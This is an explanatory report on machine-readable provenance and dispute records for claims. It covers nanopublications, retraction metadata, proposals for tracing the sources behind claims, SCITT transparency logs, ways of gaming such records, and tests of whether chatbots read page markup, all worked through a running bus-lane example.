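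The beetle example suggests some reasons why more people don't use nanopublications. Page thinks the synonymy could fit into one triple, a statement made of a subject, a relation and an object, but the nanopublication used 33. Its source link led him to a login page instead of the paper, and he found no way to get from the paper to the nanopublication. It identified the beetle names by their entries in one dataset instead of by more widely used identifiers, and the only well-known identifier in it was the author's ORCID. Page fears that researchers will publish nanopublications to fill out their CVs, in formats that nobody else can easily use.

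His complaint about overhead fits the older data too. In the 2018 collection, assertions made up only 16% of the triples, while provenance and publication details made up 68%. Provenance is much of what readers want from a claim record, so a high share of it isn't a fault in itself. A source link that readers can't open is a more serious problem. Biology probably had a head start because its databases already gave identifiers to genes, drugs and species, whereas a subject like "journey times on Mill Road" has no standard identifier. The network is also young in its current form, and Kuhn (2026), its lead developer, calls it "stable, but still early stage".

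### Retracting and disputing an assertion

Since nobody can edit a nanopublication, any change of status has to be a new nanopublication that points to the old one. The rules in Nanopub Registry's *If I find an error in a nanopublication* depend on who is objecting:

| Action | Who can do it | What happens to the original |
|---|---|---|
| Retract | Only the original signer | It stays available, but registries mark it as invalid |
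| Supersede | Only the original signer | The same, with a link to a corrected version |
| Comment, dispute or correct | Anyone | Nothing, but the objection joins the public record |

Balseiro's specification gives software a small vocabulary for these links, including "supports", "disputes" and "qualifies". In one example, a researcher publishes the statement that pigeons can pass a modified mirror test and marks it as disputing an earlier claim that only great apes recognise themselves. She could also dispute only a single phrase of the earlier claim. The project still has to pilot these links with research groups, according to its funder, NLnet.

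This comes closer to the dispute status of a claim record than anything in C2PA or ClaimReview. It names the objector and can include the grounds for the objection, and the original author can't delete it. But the author's copy doesn't show it. In *How to automatically find out whether a nanopublication is retracted?*, Scherbakov (2025) described downloading a retracted nanopublication and finding no sign of the retraction in the file. Kuhn pointed him to a query that returns the latest version of a nanopublication. An empty result meant either that the author had retracted it or that nobody had properly published it. Kuhn then wrote a second query that also identifies the retraction. There was no ready-made query for disputes, though he offered to write one.

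A signature also doesn't show whether the signer is a serious researcher or one of a thousand fake accounts. The registries therefore calculate a trust score, starting from a short list of known accounts (14 in May 2026) that share a fixed budget. Each account keeps 10% of what it receives and divides the rest among the accounts it endorses:

share passed to each endorsed account = 0.9 × endorser's share / number of accounts endorsed

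If a researcher with a share of 0.05 endorses five colleagues, each gets 0.009. If she endorses 1,000 fake accounts instead, each gets 0.000045. The total is 0.045 either way, so creating fake accounts gains her no extra trust, whereas in Community Notes extra accounts can help a group fake agreement. The registries limit how much each account can publish according to its score, but every trusted account gets a minimum allowance, so the 1,000 accounts may still be able to publish a great deal between them. *A Robust Decentralized Infrastructure for Trust-Aware Open Knowledge Sharing* leaves tests against hostile accounts for future work.

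### Labels for supporting and contrasting citations

Most scientists express disagreement in ordinary papers, where a citation looks the same whether the author relies on the earlier work or rejects it. The subscription service scite tries to distinguish the two with software that reads the text around each citation and labels it as supporting, contrasting or merely mentioning the cited work, according to *Where Do Your Citations Come From?* (2026). The paper adds that who is citing also matters, because a contrasting citation from an independent researcher means something very different from a supporting one by a co-author.

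A citation labelled "contrasting" does not always dispute the earlier work. *Citing Less Critically* (2026), which uses a language model to apply the same three labels to papers about language processing, counts a citation as contrasting if the earlier work contradicts the new paper, but also if it is a competing method or a baseline that the new paper improves on. Improving on a method doesn't make its published results false, so software that converted these labels directly into dispute statuses would record many disputes that nobody had raised.

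Overall accuracy is also a poor guide to the "contrasting" label, the one that matters most here, because contrasting citations are likely to be the rarest. Suppose 40 of 1,000 citations are contrasting, and a classifier correctly identifies 95% of the contrasting citations and 95% of the others. It would find 38 of the 40 but also mislabel 48 of the other 960 as contrasting, so more than half of its "contrasting" labels would be wrong. To judge such a label, a reader needs to know how often that label is right.

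Authors could avoid the guesswork by labelling their own citations. *Open Science Retreat #2* describes a form in which researchers publish each citation as a nanopublication and choose a type such as "extends" or "uses method in". Labelling takes extra work, and authors may be reluctant to record that they dispute a colleague's paper, but the label comes from somebody who knows why the citation is there.

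### How a publisher registers a retraction

When a journal retracts a paper, it normally leaves the paper online and publishes a separate notice. Each has its own DOI, a permanent identifier that the publisher registers with Crossref, a membership organisation that distributes data about publications. The publisher links to the paper only in the notice's entry, and Crossref then automatically adds a link to the notice in the paper's entry, according to Crossref's *Registering updates*. This lets a reader who looks up the original learn about something published later, which a C2PA manifest can't do. In separate guidance, Crossref asks publishers to put "RETRACTED:" before the paper's title in its entry.

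Many publishers never registered their retractions with Crossref. In September 2023, Crossref had records of about 14,000 retractions and the database of Retraction Watch, a news site that tracks them, had about 43,000, according to EASE's *Crossref acquires and opens Retraction Watch data* (2023). Together they covered about 50,000, so Crossref's own records lacked roughly 36,000, although some of those papers may not have had a Crossref DOI.

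Crossref bought the database that month and made it free. It later added the retractions to its API, with a field showing whether each report came from the publisher or from Retraction Watch. Crossref had never before supplemented its records with a third party's data. Retraction Watch staff check every entry by hand and update the data every working day. A retraction can therefore appear in Crossref's records even if the publisher doesn't report it.

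Crossref's main interface doesn't include the reason for a retraction, so programs have to get it from a separate file, described in Crossref's *Retraction Watch*. The reason matters because a retracted paper isn't necessarily wrong. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (Gracia, 2026) sorted the notices for about 12,650 retracted papers and found that 27% cited errors or unreliable results, 11% plagiarism and 10% duplicate publication. A journal might retract the second copy of a sound study only because it duplicates the first.

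Publishers and databases also need to agree on how to pass the status along. A group of 26 representatives spent two years on this, according to Retraction Watch's *How you can help improve the visibility of retractions* (2024). The result was *Communication of Retractions, Removals, and Expressions of Concern (CREC)* (2024), in which NISO, the US information standards body, recommends how to create, transfer and display retraction metadata. It warns that unclear or inconsistent marking may lead researchers to keep using invalid work. Like the SBOM Minimum Elements, it isn't binding, and NISO lets organisations modify any part of it.

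### Databases that disagree about the same paper

Schneider, Lee and colleagues (2023) compared Crossref, Retraction Watch and two citation databases, Scopus and Web of Science, as of April 2023. They found 49,924 publications that at least one of the four sources marked as retracted. Of these, 10,512 (21%) also appeared in a source that did not mark them as retracted. Scopus did not mark 32% of the publications it covered from the full set of 49,924, compared with 7% for Crossref and 4% for Web of Science.

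Not all of these are missed retractions. When the researchers examined 201 of the publications by hand, they found 115 retracted papers and 59 retraction notices, which a database had apparently mistaken for retracted papers. In those 59 cases, the source that did not mark the publication as retracted was right.

*Analyzing the Consistency of Retraction Indexing* extended the comparison to 11 databases and again found low agreement. Retraction marks can also disappear. A dataset linked to the original study, *Assessing the agreement in retraction indexing across 4 multidisciplinary sources*, tracks publications that Crossref marked as retracted in April 2023 but not in July 2024. Some of those changes may be corrections of mislabelled notices. A program that stored the earlier status and never checked again would keep any such mistake.

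### Citations after retraction

Only about 5% of citations to retracted papers acknowledge the retraction, according to *NISO's Communication of Retractions, Removals and Expressions of Concern (CREC) Recommended Practice* (Bakker, 2025). Some of the other 95% may be harmless, such as those that cite the paper only as an example of a method. But a reader can't tell from these citations that the paper was retracted.

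Better databases alone would not stop people from citing retracted papers. Gracia drew 400 papers at random from those retracted at least two years earlier and looked them up in OpenAlex, a free database of research. OpenAlex had 397 of them and correctly marked 392 as retracted. Yet 212 of the 397 (53%) had at least one citation from a work published a year or more after the retraction. The one-year gap excludes many citations, though probably not all, from works finished before the retraction.

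The median number of late citations for these papers was one, but a single paper received 637 of the 2,210 total. Gracia also tried to use an AI model to check how citing authors used the retracted work, but publishers' websites blocked many of its visits. Of the 24 citations the model could confirm, none mentioned the retraction and 15 relied on the retracted paper's results. He treats these as individual cases because the check fell short of the standard he had set in advance.

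OpenAlex had the correct status, but authors often cite from a saved PDF or copy a reference from somebody else's list, and neither changes when a journal retracts the paper. Copies made for AI systems have the same problem. Gracia found no mention of the retraction for 79% of the retracted papers in one collection used to train language models.

These copies and citations show the correct status only if somebody adds it. Crossref's Crossmark button shows readers a paper's current status, and Crossref says any website that displays the paper can add the button at no extra charge. The Problematic Paper Screener, a tool for finding suspect papers, reuses the retraction data, according to Crossref's webinar *Exploring Retraction Watch Data in Crossref* (2025). A journal could similarly check every new manuscript's reference list against the database. This would catch new citations of retracted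 papers, but papers already in print would need repeated checks.

News stories are harder to check because they seldom have a reference list. The journalists in Britain and Finland who wanted software to warn them about retractions would first need a record of which papers each story relied on.

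## Proposals for a bill of materials for claims

Two recent proposals would have software list the sources behind almost anything people publish, from research papers to social media posts. Forethought outlined "provenance tracing" in December 2025, and two people at the Future of Life Foundation (FLF) proposed the "full epistemic stack". "Epistemic" means related to knowledge, and a stack is a set of technologies that build on each other. Both proposals are outlines rather than working systems.

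### Provenance tracing

Under Forethought's proposal, a reader who tapped on the 18% in the bus-lane article would see a tree of everything the figure rests on, or a one-screen "trust digest" explaining why it seems reliable or contested. To produce these, the software would do four things:

1. It splits the article into atomic claims, each a single statement, and tags them. The tags on the 18% would show that the newspaper took it from elsewhere and that it is a matter of fact, not opinion.
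2. It follows the citations to the council report and on to the dataset. If the reporter had given no source, the software would estimate where the figure probably came from.
3. It calculates reliability scores from the quality of the sources at each level, allowing for conflicts of interest and for sources that cite each other in circles.
4. It stores the results in public databases that keep old versions and let people endorse or object to a single link.

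Objecting to one link can be more precise than objecting to a whole claim. If the council had found the 18% on only two routes, a critic could accept its report and object only to the link between the report and the article's headline.

Forethought sees no obvious technical obstacle but acknowledges several difficulties. Language models make mistakes, and these accumulate when each step relies on the one before. If the software traced each link correctly 95% of the time and its errors were independent, it would trace an entire three-link chain correctly 86% of the time and a ten-link chain 60% of the time. Covering everything would also be expensive. And because the system makes most sense at a large scale, the people who build the first version will get little feedback on their design choices. Forethought proposes starting with parts that are useful on their own, such as an index of Wikipedia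 or arXiv that records the evidence behind each claim, and making sure the parts can work together later.

### Notes across the whole web

Forethought's companion idea, "community notes for everything", would place short notes beside misleading content on any website. AI systems would write the notes, and other software would predict whether a large consensus of readers would find each one helpful. Readers' reactions would show how accurate the predictions were.

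This would avoid the wait for volunteers to rate each note. AI writers on X have not shortened that wait. But the first readers would see a note because software predicted that people would agree on it, before anyone had.

Forethought estimates that using a model to write notes on posts would cost $0.01 to $0.10 per post. It assumes that a high-quality model needs about 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) to decide whether a post needs a note, work out what the note should cover and write it. It calls this a very rough guess and thinks 10,000 is probably too many. At 10,000 tokens, the same prices would give $0.10 to $1 per post. For a post with 5,000 readers, $0.10 is 0.002 cents per reader.

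The estimate covers thinking and writing, but not investigation like that which uncovered the sensor fault. No model could have found that fault by thinking about the newspaper article for 1,000 tokens. Forethought expects the main obstacles to be social. People may not adopt the notes, or may not trust good versions more than misleading ones.

### The full epistemic stack

*A Knowledge Commons for the 21st Century*, which Goldhaber and Sourbut wrote in a personal capacity, separates the collection of information from its structure, and both from any judgement about what to believe.

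| Layer | What it holds | In the bus-lane case |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Observations, data and who recorded them | The sensor readings and the team that runs the sensors |
| Structure: inference | What each claim rests on | The article rests on the report, which rests on the dataset |
| Structure: discourse | Replies, counterarguments and refutations | The engineer's correction |
| Assessment | How far to believe the claim | Each application decides for its own users |

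They think people can agree on the state of a debate much more easily than on its conclusion. The council and the taxi drivers' association might never agree about bus lanes, but both could accept a list of the objections to the 18% figure and the replies to them.

No single organisation would have to run the system. Several institutions similar to public libraries could each maintain the records for some subjects and let outsiders endorse or criticise those records. Alternatively, anyone could contribute records, and applications would have to filter out the bad ones.

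Goldhaber and Sourbut have "a long list of cautionary tales" about earlier projects that achieved little, and they suspect that getting people to use the system will be the hardest part. They believe this attempt can go better because language models can now do the clerical work of tracing sources. In June 2026, Sourbut and Jacobson's *Lab Leaks, Black Holes, and Eggs* announced a competition with about $200,000 in prizes for ways of using AI to build reliable knowledge bases about real cases.

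### Whether to store a score

The two proposals differ most on reliability scores. Forethought would calculate them as part of the shared system. Goldhaber and Sourbut want trust to be "a late-binding property", meaning each application works it out when somebody asks a question. They believe some technologies have failed to scale because they assigned explicit probabilities too rigidly or applied fixed rules regardless of context.

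Combining several ratings into one score can hide a low rating. Suppose software rates the newspaper's copying of the figure at 0.9, the council's analysis at 0.8 and the sensor data at 0.3. Forethought's sketch doesn't specify a formula for combining them. Multiplying the three gives 0.22, taking the lowest gives 0.30, and averaging them gives 0.67. A reader who saw only "0.67" couldn't tell that the sensor data were so weak.

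The argument for scores is that few people will open a provenance tree. Busy readers need a summary, and search engines need a way to rank results. Goldhaber and Sourbut partly accept this, since they expect applications to prepare common assessments in advance. Forethought allows that users may want to customise their assessments. This leaves open whether scores belong in the shared record.

Leaving scores out of the shared record seems safer. A bad score in one application misleads only that application's users, but a bad score in the shared record could mislead the users of every application that relies on it. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* also warns of "trust lock-in", in which an early, mediocre tool may win people's trust and then be hard to replace, especially if it recommends itself over its rivals. Forethought expects AI to do more and more of the work of building such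 tools, so the hard part will eventually be getting people to trust the right ones. It recommends open systems with an audit trail that outsiders can inspect.

### Two early prototypes

Anulum's *Answer Bill of Materials* describes AnswerBOM, a record of the evidence behind a single AI answer. In the example, a chatbot tells a customer that refunds are available within 30 days. The record lists the claim's verdict ("supported"), its support score (0.91), the matching policy document and the date of the evidence. A claim can also be marked "unsupported" or "contradicted". "Supported" means that the answer agrees with the company's own documents, so a wrong answer would still get that verdict if the refund policy on file were out of date. The format has no field for an outsider's objection.

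*Epistemic Audit Graph*, a prototype aimed partly at disputes on Wikipedia, focuses on what happens to a claim after somebody challenges it. A claim can be proposed, contested, weakened, parked or reopened. When people park a claim, they record the reason and the conditions for reopening it. For example, they could park the 18% figure until somebody publishes corrected sensor data. Software checks that the required fields are present, and people decide whether the evidence is good enough.

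### A public log of signed statements

A claim record needs a place to record disputes where the publisher can't delete them. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, has a design called SCITT that could help. The IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)* lists it as a proposed standard, dated June 2026. SCITT is meant for software, but Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues write in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* that it would also suit other kinds of supply chain.

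The engineer who found the sensor fault could use it like this:

1. She writes that the sensors discarded trips longer than forty minutes, and signs the statement. It identifies her as the issuer and the dataset as the subject.
2. A "transparency service" checks her signature and applies its registration policy, which may be strict or may admit anyone whose identity it can confirm.
3. The service adds her statement to a log. Nobody, including the service, can later change, delete or reorder the entries without auditors being able to detect it.
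4. The service gives her a receipt, which readers can check without contacting the service.

Receipts stay short even if the log is long. In the method that Birkholz and colleagues use as an example, the service hashes every statement, combines the hashes in pairs, and keeps combining the results in pairs until a single hash covers the whole log. To confirm that a statement is in a log of eight, a reader needs three other hashes. Each doubling of the log adds one more, so a log of a million statements needs about 20.

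Different issuers can make conflicting statements about the same subject, and readers choose whom to trust. The log therefore stores disagreements without settling them, which fits Goldhaber and Sourbut's wish to leave decisions about trust to the application.

Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that registration proves who made a statement but not that it is true, and that issuers can register only some of their statements, or none. The standard also doesn't cover how people learn about changes, so the engineer's statement could be in the log for years without the newspaper knowing. Somebody would have to write software that regularly searched the log for the newspaper's sources.

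### A record for the bus-lane claim

Neither proposal includes a complete example, but their parts are enough to construct one. Suppose the newspaper published its article on 14 March 2026 and signed this record a week later.

| Field | Value | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | bus-lanes/2026-03-14/edition-1/sentence-2 | The newspaper |
| Exact wording | "New bus lanes have cut journey times by 18%" | The newspaper |
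| Author of the claim | The reporter | The newspaper |
| Source 1 | Council report, version 1. Dependence: the article repeats its figure | The newspaper |
| Source 2 | Bus travel-time dataset, version 1. Dependence: the council computed the figure from the trip times | The council |
| Source 3 | Withheld (confidential interview). Dependence: background only | The newspaper |
| Unknown | Which software the sensors were running | The newspaper |
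| Checks | A copy editor compared the figure with the report on 13 March, and it matched. She did not check the data | The newspaper |
| Disputes | None in the log on 21 March 2026 | The log |
| Author and version of the record | The newspaper, version 1 | The newspaper |

The identifier refers to one sentence in one edition. If the newspaper rewrote the sentence, the new wording would need a new identifier, and the copy editor's check would not apply to it.

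The last column matters because the newspaper has an interest in how its claim looks. The newspaper can state what it relied on, but it shouldn't control the list of disputes. A reader's software would fetch that list from the log each time. The disputes entry includes a date because "none" means only that the log contained no disputes on that day.

### Passing a fault up the chain

On 14 August, the engineer marks version 1 of the dataset as faulty and specifies that the fault affects the trip times. Software then looks for everything that uses those times, then for everything that uses those results, and so on. This is what it finds:

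| Item | Dependence | New status |
|---|---|---|
| The council report's 18% | Computed from the trip times | Needs review |
| The article's 18% | Repeats the report | Needs review |
| A councillor's "nearly a fifth quicker" | Repeats the article | Needs review |
| Another article's count of the city's sensors | Uses the dataset's list of sensors | Not affected |

The software can leave the sensor count unflagged because the records specify the type of dependence. If the records showed only that all four items "cite" the dataset, the software would have to flag the sensor count too, and people who get too many pointless warnings stop reading them.

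It may seem timid to mark the article's claim "needs review" instead of "false", but the fault doesn't show how fast the buses really were. Suppose the average trip took 25 minutes before the lanes opened and, according to the faulty data, 20.5 minutes afterwards, which is 18% less. If the discarded trips took 50 minutes on average, the true change depends on how many there were:

| Share of trips that the sensors discarded | True average afterwards | True reduction |
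|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 20.6 minutes | 17.8% |
| 5% | 22.0 minutes | 12.1% |
| 15% | 24.9 minutes | 0.3% |

In the first case, the newspaper's 18% is still correct after rounding. In the last case, the lanes made almost no difference. Software that follows links between records can't tell these cases apart, so somebody has to redo the calculation. A claim might also have a second, independent source. If the bus company's satellite logs supported the 18%, the claim could hold even if the sensor data were worthless.

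The next version of the record would contain these changes:

| Field | New value |
|---|---|
| Status | Needs review since 14 August 2026 |
| Reason | Source 2 is faulty |
| Disputes | Issuer: the sensor team's engineer. Target: dataset, version 1. Grounds: the sensors discarded trips longer than forty minutes after the lanes opened. Outcome: the council has not replied |
| Checks | Added: Figure Check rated the claim "Unproven" on 1 September |
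| What would settle it | A new calculation from corrected data |

The status "needs review" can apply even when nobody is investigating the claim, unlike the VEX status "under investigation". The record should therefore show who is responsible for the review, if anyone, and how long the claim has been waiting.

Other projects have similar mechanisms. *Epistemic Audit Graph* passes uncertainty from a piece of evidence through an inference to the resulting claim. *TAIBOM* (2025), an extension of the SBOM to AI systems, passes statements about the integrity of datasets, models and software along the chain of components. Integrity is easier to pass on than uncertainty, because a program can test whether a file has changed but not whether a conclusion still follows from the evidence.

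### How far the comparison with software holds

The SBOM was modelled on the list of parts that a factory needs to make a product. One of its early organisers in the US government called it "a stolen analogy" in an interview with Open Source Security (2026). The idea was useful even though software differs from factory goods in many ways. The same may be true of claims, but some of the fields that CISA and its partners ask for in an SBOM transfer much better than others.

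| In software | In a claim record | How well it carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Author of the SBOM and producer of the component | Author of the record and author of the claim | Well |
| Version, timestamp and signature | The same | Well |
| Values marked unknown or withheld | Unknown or confidential sources | Well |
| VEX status with a reason | "Needs review" or "not affected", with a reason | Well |
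| Hash of a component | Hash of a passage | Only for exact copies |
| Component name and identifier | Identifier of a claim | Badly |
| Dependency relationship | What the claim rests on, and how | Partly |
| Complete list of components | Complete list of sources | Badly |

The software fields that carry over well to claims mostly describe who did something, when, and what they left out. A newspaper can fill these in honestly without settling whether the claim is true. "Withheld" may be even more useful for claims than for software, because a newspaper can use it to acknowledge a confidential source without revealing who it is.

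Identifying a claim is much harder. A software component usually has an entry in a public repository, and its identifier points to that entry. Nobody keeps a register of claims, so if software fails to recognise that the councillor's "nearly a fifth quicker" restates the newspaper's 18%, the engineer's correction won't reach the councillor. SCITT doesn't solve this, because it groups statements by subject only if their issuers have agreed on a name for it.

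Defenders can answer that a record needs to identify only one passage in one document, as the bus-lane record does. A separate signed statement could then link the councillor's words to the article, and anyone who thought the match was wrong could dispute it. Goldhaber and Sourbut add that AI makes exact formats less important, because software can now recognise the same information in different forms. This is a good answer for close copies, but loose paraphrases would still have to be matched to the claims they restate, and Google's Reviewed Claims feature failed at that kind of matching.

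Dependence is also less clear-cut for claims. An analyst can, in principle, examine a program and find out whether it contains ZipLib. But even the reporter may not know whether she relied on the council report or had already decided the lanes were working after a ride on the number 12. The effect of a flaw differs too. A serious flaw in one component can make a whole program unsafe, however good the other components are, whereas a claim with two independent sources can lose one and still stand.

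The defence is that nobody has to settle these questions permanently. Forethought's proposal would let a critic challenge the newspaper's account of what it relied on by objecting to individual links. Software has a similar problem, because experts often disagree about whether a flawed component endangers a program. The record could also state whether a claim needs all of its sources or any one of them, though authors would have to fill in another field. This defence seems sound for figures and quotations, which usually have an identifiable source. It works less well for a sentence like "residents have warmed to the bus lanes", which may rest on dozens of conversations and a general impression.

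It is probably impossible to list every source behind a claim. Build tools can record every library they fetch, but nothing records every conversation, article and assumption that shaped a news story. As with an incomplete SBOM, it is therefore unsafe to infer that something wasn't used because the list omits it.

Defenders can point out that even an incomplete list would let the engineer reach some of the people who used her data, while at present she reaches almost none. Forethought also proposes having software infer some of the links that authors leave out. These inferred links would be useful as leads, but the record would have to mark them as guesses, because otherwise a newspaper could be blamed for relying on a source it never used.

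Finally, governments pushed companies to produce SBOMs, but no customer has similar power to demand claim records from newspapers, politicians or social media users. A law that made newspapers list their sources would be dangerous, because officials could use it to expose informants or punish critical papers.

Both proposals try to avoid making records mandatory. Software could build the records from public documents without the authors' help. Forethought suggests starting with customers who already care about reliability, such as developers of AI systems for fields where mistakes have serious consequences, or scientists who want to know which findings are robust. It compares these users to weather forecasters, since few people look at satellite data directly but many benefit from the forecasts. Forethought also hopes that honest authors will want to show their sources once readers expect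 it.

Having outsiders build the records is a plausible way to start, but the collection would be uneven. Outsiders can't record what only the author knows, such as a confidential interview or a copy editor's check, and authors who have more to hide have less reason to supply that information.

### Gaming the record

If readers and software start to rely on claim records, people will try to manipulate them, for example by making a single source look like several. Suppose the council revises its report and cites the newspaper article as further evidence that journeys are faster, and a local blog then cites both. A reader sees three documents that agree, although all three rest on one faulty dataset. If a scoring program gave each document a 70% chance of being right and treated them as independent, it would calculate a 97.3% chance (1 − 0.3³) that at least one was right, instead of the 70%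 it would get by counting them as one source.

Circular citations can arise without any dishonesty. Software can find them by following links until it returns to a document it has already visited, but careful versioning can hide the circle. For example, an article cites a report, and a revised version of the report then cites the article. The two versions have different identifiers, so the chain never returns to its starting point. To detect the circle, the software would have to treat all versions of a document as one.

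Forethought also wants its system to detect citation cartels, groups of authors who cite each other to raise their standing. These are harder to identify, because specialists in a narrow subject also cite each other often for legitimate reasons. An unusual citation pattern may justify a closer look, but not an automatic penalty.

Another method is to invent sources. A reference to a report that doesn't exist is easy to catch if somebody checks the link. It's harder to notice that a real document doesn't support the claim, and Forethought suggests a "does the paper actually say that?" button for such cases. The hardest to detect is a fake source with a genuine history. A lobbying group could set up an institute, have an AI system write a study of bus lanes, and publish it under a valid signature. Every entry in the record would be correct, including the institute's name and the date. Forethought's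 remark, in a sketch of possible futures, that "it's hard to fake provenance" applies to forging somebody else's signature but not to creating a new source, which is easy. The record's best protection is that it names the institute, so readers can ask who pays for it and what else it has published.

Disputes are the easiest part of the record to abuse. In the same essay, Forethought warns that people could use AI to produce convincing material that casts doubt on institutions and on the tools people use to find out what is true. If a dispute costs as much to write as one of Forethought's notes, 10,000 disputes would cost between $100 and $1,000. If council staff spent fifteen minutes answering each one, the work would take 2,500 hours, more than a year for one person. Some of the disputes might be justified, so the staff couldn't safely ignore them all.

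Goldhaber and Sourbut think a log that keeps everything offers some protection, because someone who attacks a claim in bad faith can't erase the evidence for it and can only add an entry that others can answer. But they concede that storing and processing everything raises practical problems, and that bias can return whenever somebody summarises the log. An attacker can exploit the need for summaries by flooding the log with disputes, because nobody will read 10,000 entries and most people will see only a label such as "heavily disputed".

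The record could limit the damage by requiring every dispute to identify the link it challenges and give grounds. Software could then group disputes with the same grounds, so that 10,000 copies of one objection would appear as one. Applications could show the strongest objections and their outcomes instead of the number of disputes. A transparency service could use its registration policy to limit how many disputes each issuer files. SCITT requires services to publish their policies in the log, so outsiders could see whether a service was turning critics away. But a strict policy would also exclude some honest people, such as a water engineer who knows why the buses were queuing but doesn't want her employer to see her name.

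The rule for passing on faults also needs protection against abuse. If any dispute about a dataset marked every dependent claim "needs review", one person could quickly put hundreds of inconvenient claims under suspicion. In the bus-lane case, the fault notice came from the team that runs the sensors, so there was good reason to pass it on at once. An outsider's dispute could appear beside the dataset but leave the status of dependent claims unchanged until the data's owner, or a checker the reader trusts, confirmed it. This would slow down honest outsiders, particularly if the owner refused to admit a mistake. The CVE Program has the same problem with suppliers who deny that a flaw exists, and lets the objector appeal to somebody else. A system for claims has no authority to hear such appeals, so each application would have to choose which checkers can confirm a dispute.

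## What AI systems do with these records

Suppose the newspaper's claim record for its 18% figure includes the engineer's dispute, and somebody asks a chatbot whether the new bus lanes made journeys faster. The record can improve the answer only if it reaches the model. Most machine-readable labels on the web probably never reach a model, and those that do can make its answers better or worse.

### From a web page to an answer

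A chatbot draws on what its model learned in training and on pages it looks up while answering. The second method is usually called retrieval-augmented generation. Google's guide for website owners, published in May (Google, 2026), explains how its search features do this. Google's ranking systems find relevant pages in the search index, and other systems review those pages and write a response with links. The model also generates related searches, a technique Google calls query fan-out. A question about the bus lanes might lead to searches for "Mill Road journey times" and "council bus lane report".

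A record can drop out at every step:

| Step | What happens | What can go missing |
|---|---|---|
| Crawling | A program downloads the newspaper's article | A dispute on another site, such as the sensor team's page |
| Text extraction | Software keeps the main text and discards the rest | Markup in the page's code, and the C2PA manifest inside a picture |
| Retrieval | A search system picks the pages that seem most relevant | A fact-check that words the claim differently |
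| Prompt and answer | The model reads the selected text and summarises it | Dates, names and caveats |

Preparing training data involves a similar extraction step. Mark Williams-Cook, a search marketer, points out in Search Engine Journal that FineWeb, a widely used public collection of training text, keeps only the main text of each page. Schema.org markup usually sits in a script block, which the extraction software ignores. The large AI companies don't disclose how they prepare their training data, so some markup may survive in it.

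### Tests of whether chatbots read markup

In October 2025, the search marketing firm searchVIU tested five AI systems on a page with eight prices for imaginary toy bears, some in the visible text and others only in the code. According to its report, *Schema Markup and AI in 2025*, no system returned a price that appeared only in JSON-LD, the format Google recommends for Schema.org markup. ChatGPT found three prices, Gemini found four, and Claude missed all eight, including the visible ones. A smaller test by DEJAN found no sign that markup reached GPT-5 through OpenAI's browsing tool, though the test relied partly on GPT-5's output describing what it had received.

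Williams-Cook got a different result. He hid a company's address in the code of a page about duck T-shirts, in a block that looked like Schema.org markup but used invented terms such as "nestingGrounds" and "featherCode". ChatGPT and Perplexity both repeated the address. A program that followed the Schema.org vocabulary should have ignored the block, so the systems probably read it as ordinary text. The results may differ because the tests used different browsing tools, or because the same tool changed between tests.

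Both results are a problem for a claim record stored in a page's code. In the first case, the record is lost. In the second, it reaches the model, but the model treats a newly invented field the same as one from an agreed standard.

These tests covered pages that a chatbot fetched directly or had recently indexed. A search engine could still use markup when it builds its index, and searchVIU thinks this likely. But Google tells website owners that generative AI search requires neither structured data nor special markup, though it still recommends markup for other displays in search results. John Mueller, a Google employee speaking for himself, answered "yes, no, and it depends" when addressing whether markup helps, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *John Mueller (Personally) On If Schema Helps With LLMs & Google* (2026). Shopping results, for example, rely heavily on markup for prices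 and availability. Williams-Cook found no public confirmation from OpenAI, Anthropic or any other leading developer that its models use markup as intended.

Adding markup doesn't seem to make AI systems cite a page more often either. *We Tracked 1,885 Pages Adding Schema. AI Citations Barely Moved* (Linehan, 2026) compared pages that had added JSON-LD with 4,000 similar pages that had not. Over 30 days, citations rose by 2.4% in Google's AI Mode and 2.2% in ChatGPT, relative to the comparison pages, and both changes could be chance. Citations fell by 4.6% in AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of Google's search results. Every page in the study was already getting many citations, so markup might have more effect on pages that are rarely cited.

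None of these tests used ClaimReview. Fact-checkers who add it for chatbots may be helping an indexing system that only the company can see, but there is no public evidence of this. For now, the safest way to get a dispute to a chatbot is probably to state it in a visible sentence.

One of Williams-Cook's examples suggests that the problem also affects Google's own structured data. On one page of Google results, the AI Overview stated that a car dealership was "not closed" and gave its opening hours. Beside it, the dealership's business listing, a current, structured record from Google's own database, had a red banner reading "Permanently closed".

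### When a fact-check reaches the model

Some systems search a database of fact-checks directly, which avoids the problem of lost markup. *A Generative-AI-Driven Claim Retrieval System Capable of Detecting and Retrieving Claims* (Vykopal, Hyben and colleagues, 2025) tested one on 1,000 social media posts in ten languages. An embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers so that software can compare their meanings, first picked the 50 fact-checks closest to each post. A language model then chose the relevant ones and used summaries of fact-checks, along with their verdicts, to judge the post true, false or unverifiable.

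The fact-checks raised the scores considerably. The researchers scored the judgements with macro F1, which averages a model's scores on each of the three answers, so that a rare answer counts as much as a common one. Mistral Large scored 26.5 without the fact-checks and 63.1 with them. Llama 3.3 70B rose from 30.3 to 52.6. The researchers say Mistral Large's lead over the other models and the baselines was not statistically significant.

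Without fact-checks, both models scored slightly worse than a program that always answered "false". Since 880 of the 1,000 posts were false, such a program would score about 94 for that answer and zero for the other two, an average of 31. Even when given professional verdicts, the models were far from perfect. The posts came from a collection that links posts to existing fact-checks, so the gain applies to claims that somebody has already checked.

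Depending on the model, the selection step discarded 15% to 44% of the relevant fact-checks and 82% to 93% of the irrelevant ones. Mistral Large was one of the two models that discarded the fewest relevant fact-checks. All of these models date from 2024 or early 2025, and much stronger ones have replaced them, but any filter has to balance losing relevant fact-checks against keeping irrelevant ones.

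Another of the team's experiments supports keeping facts such as dates in separate fields. The researchers asked the embedding model, in ordinary language, for fact-checks from a certain period and compared the results with those of a conventional filter on the date field. The two lists shared only 2% of their entries, compared with 12% for requests by fact-checking site and 17% for requests by language. The date test was especially hard because each fact-check gave a single date and the request gave a range. But a conventional filter handles date ranges easily, and a system searching for disputes filed after 14 August would need such a filter.

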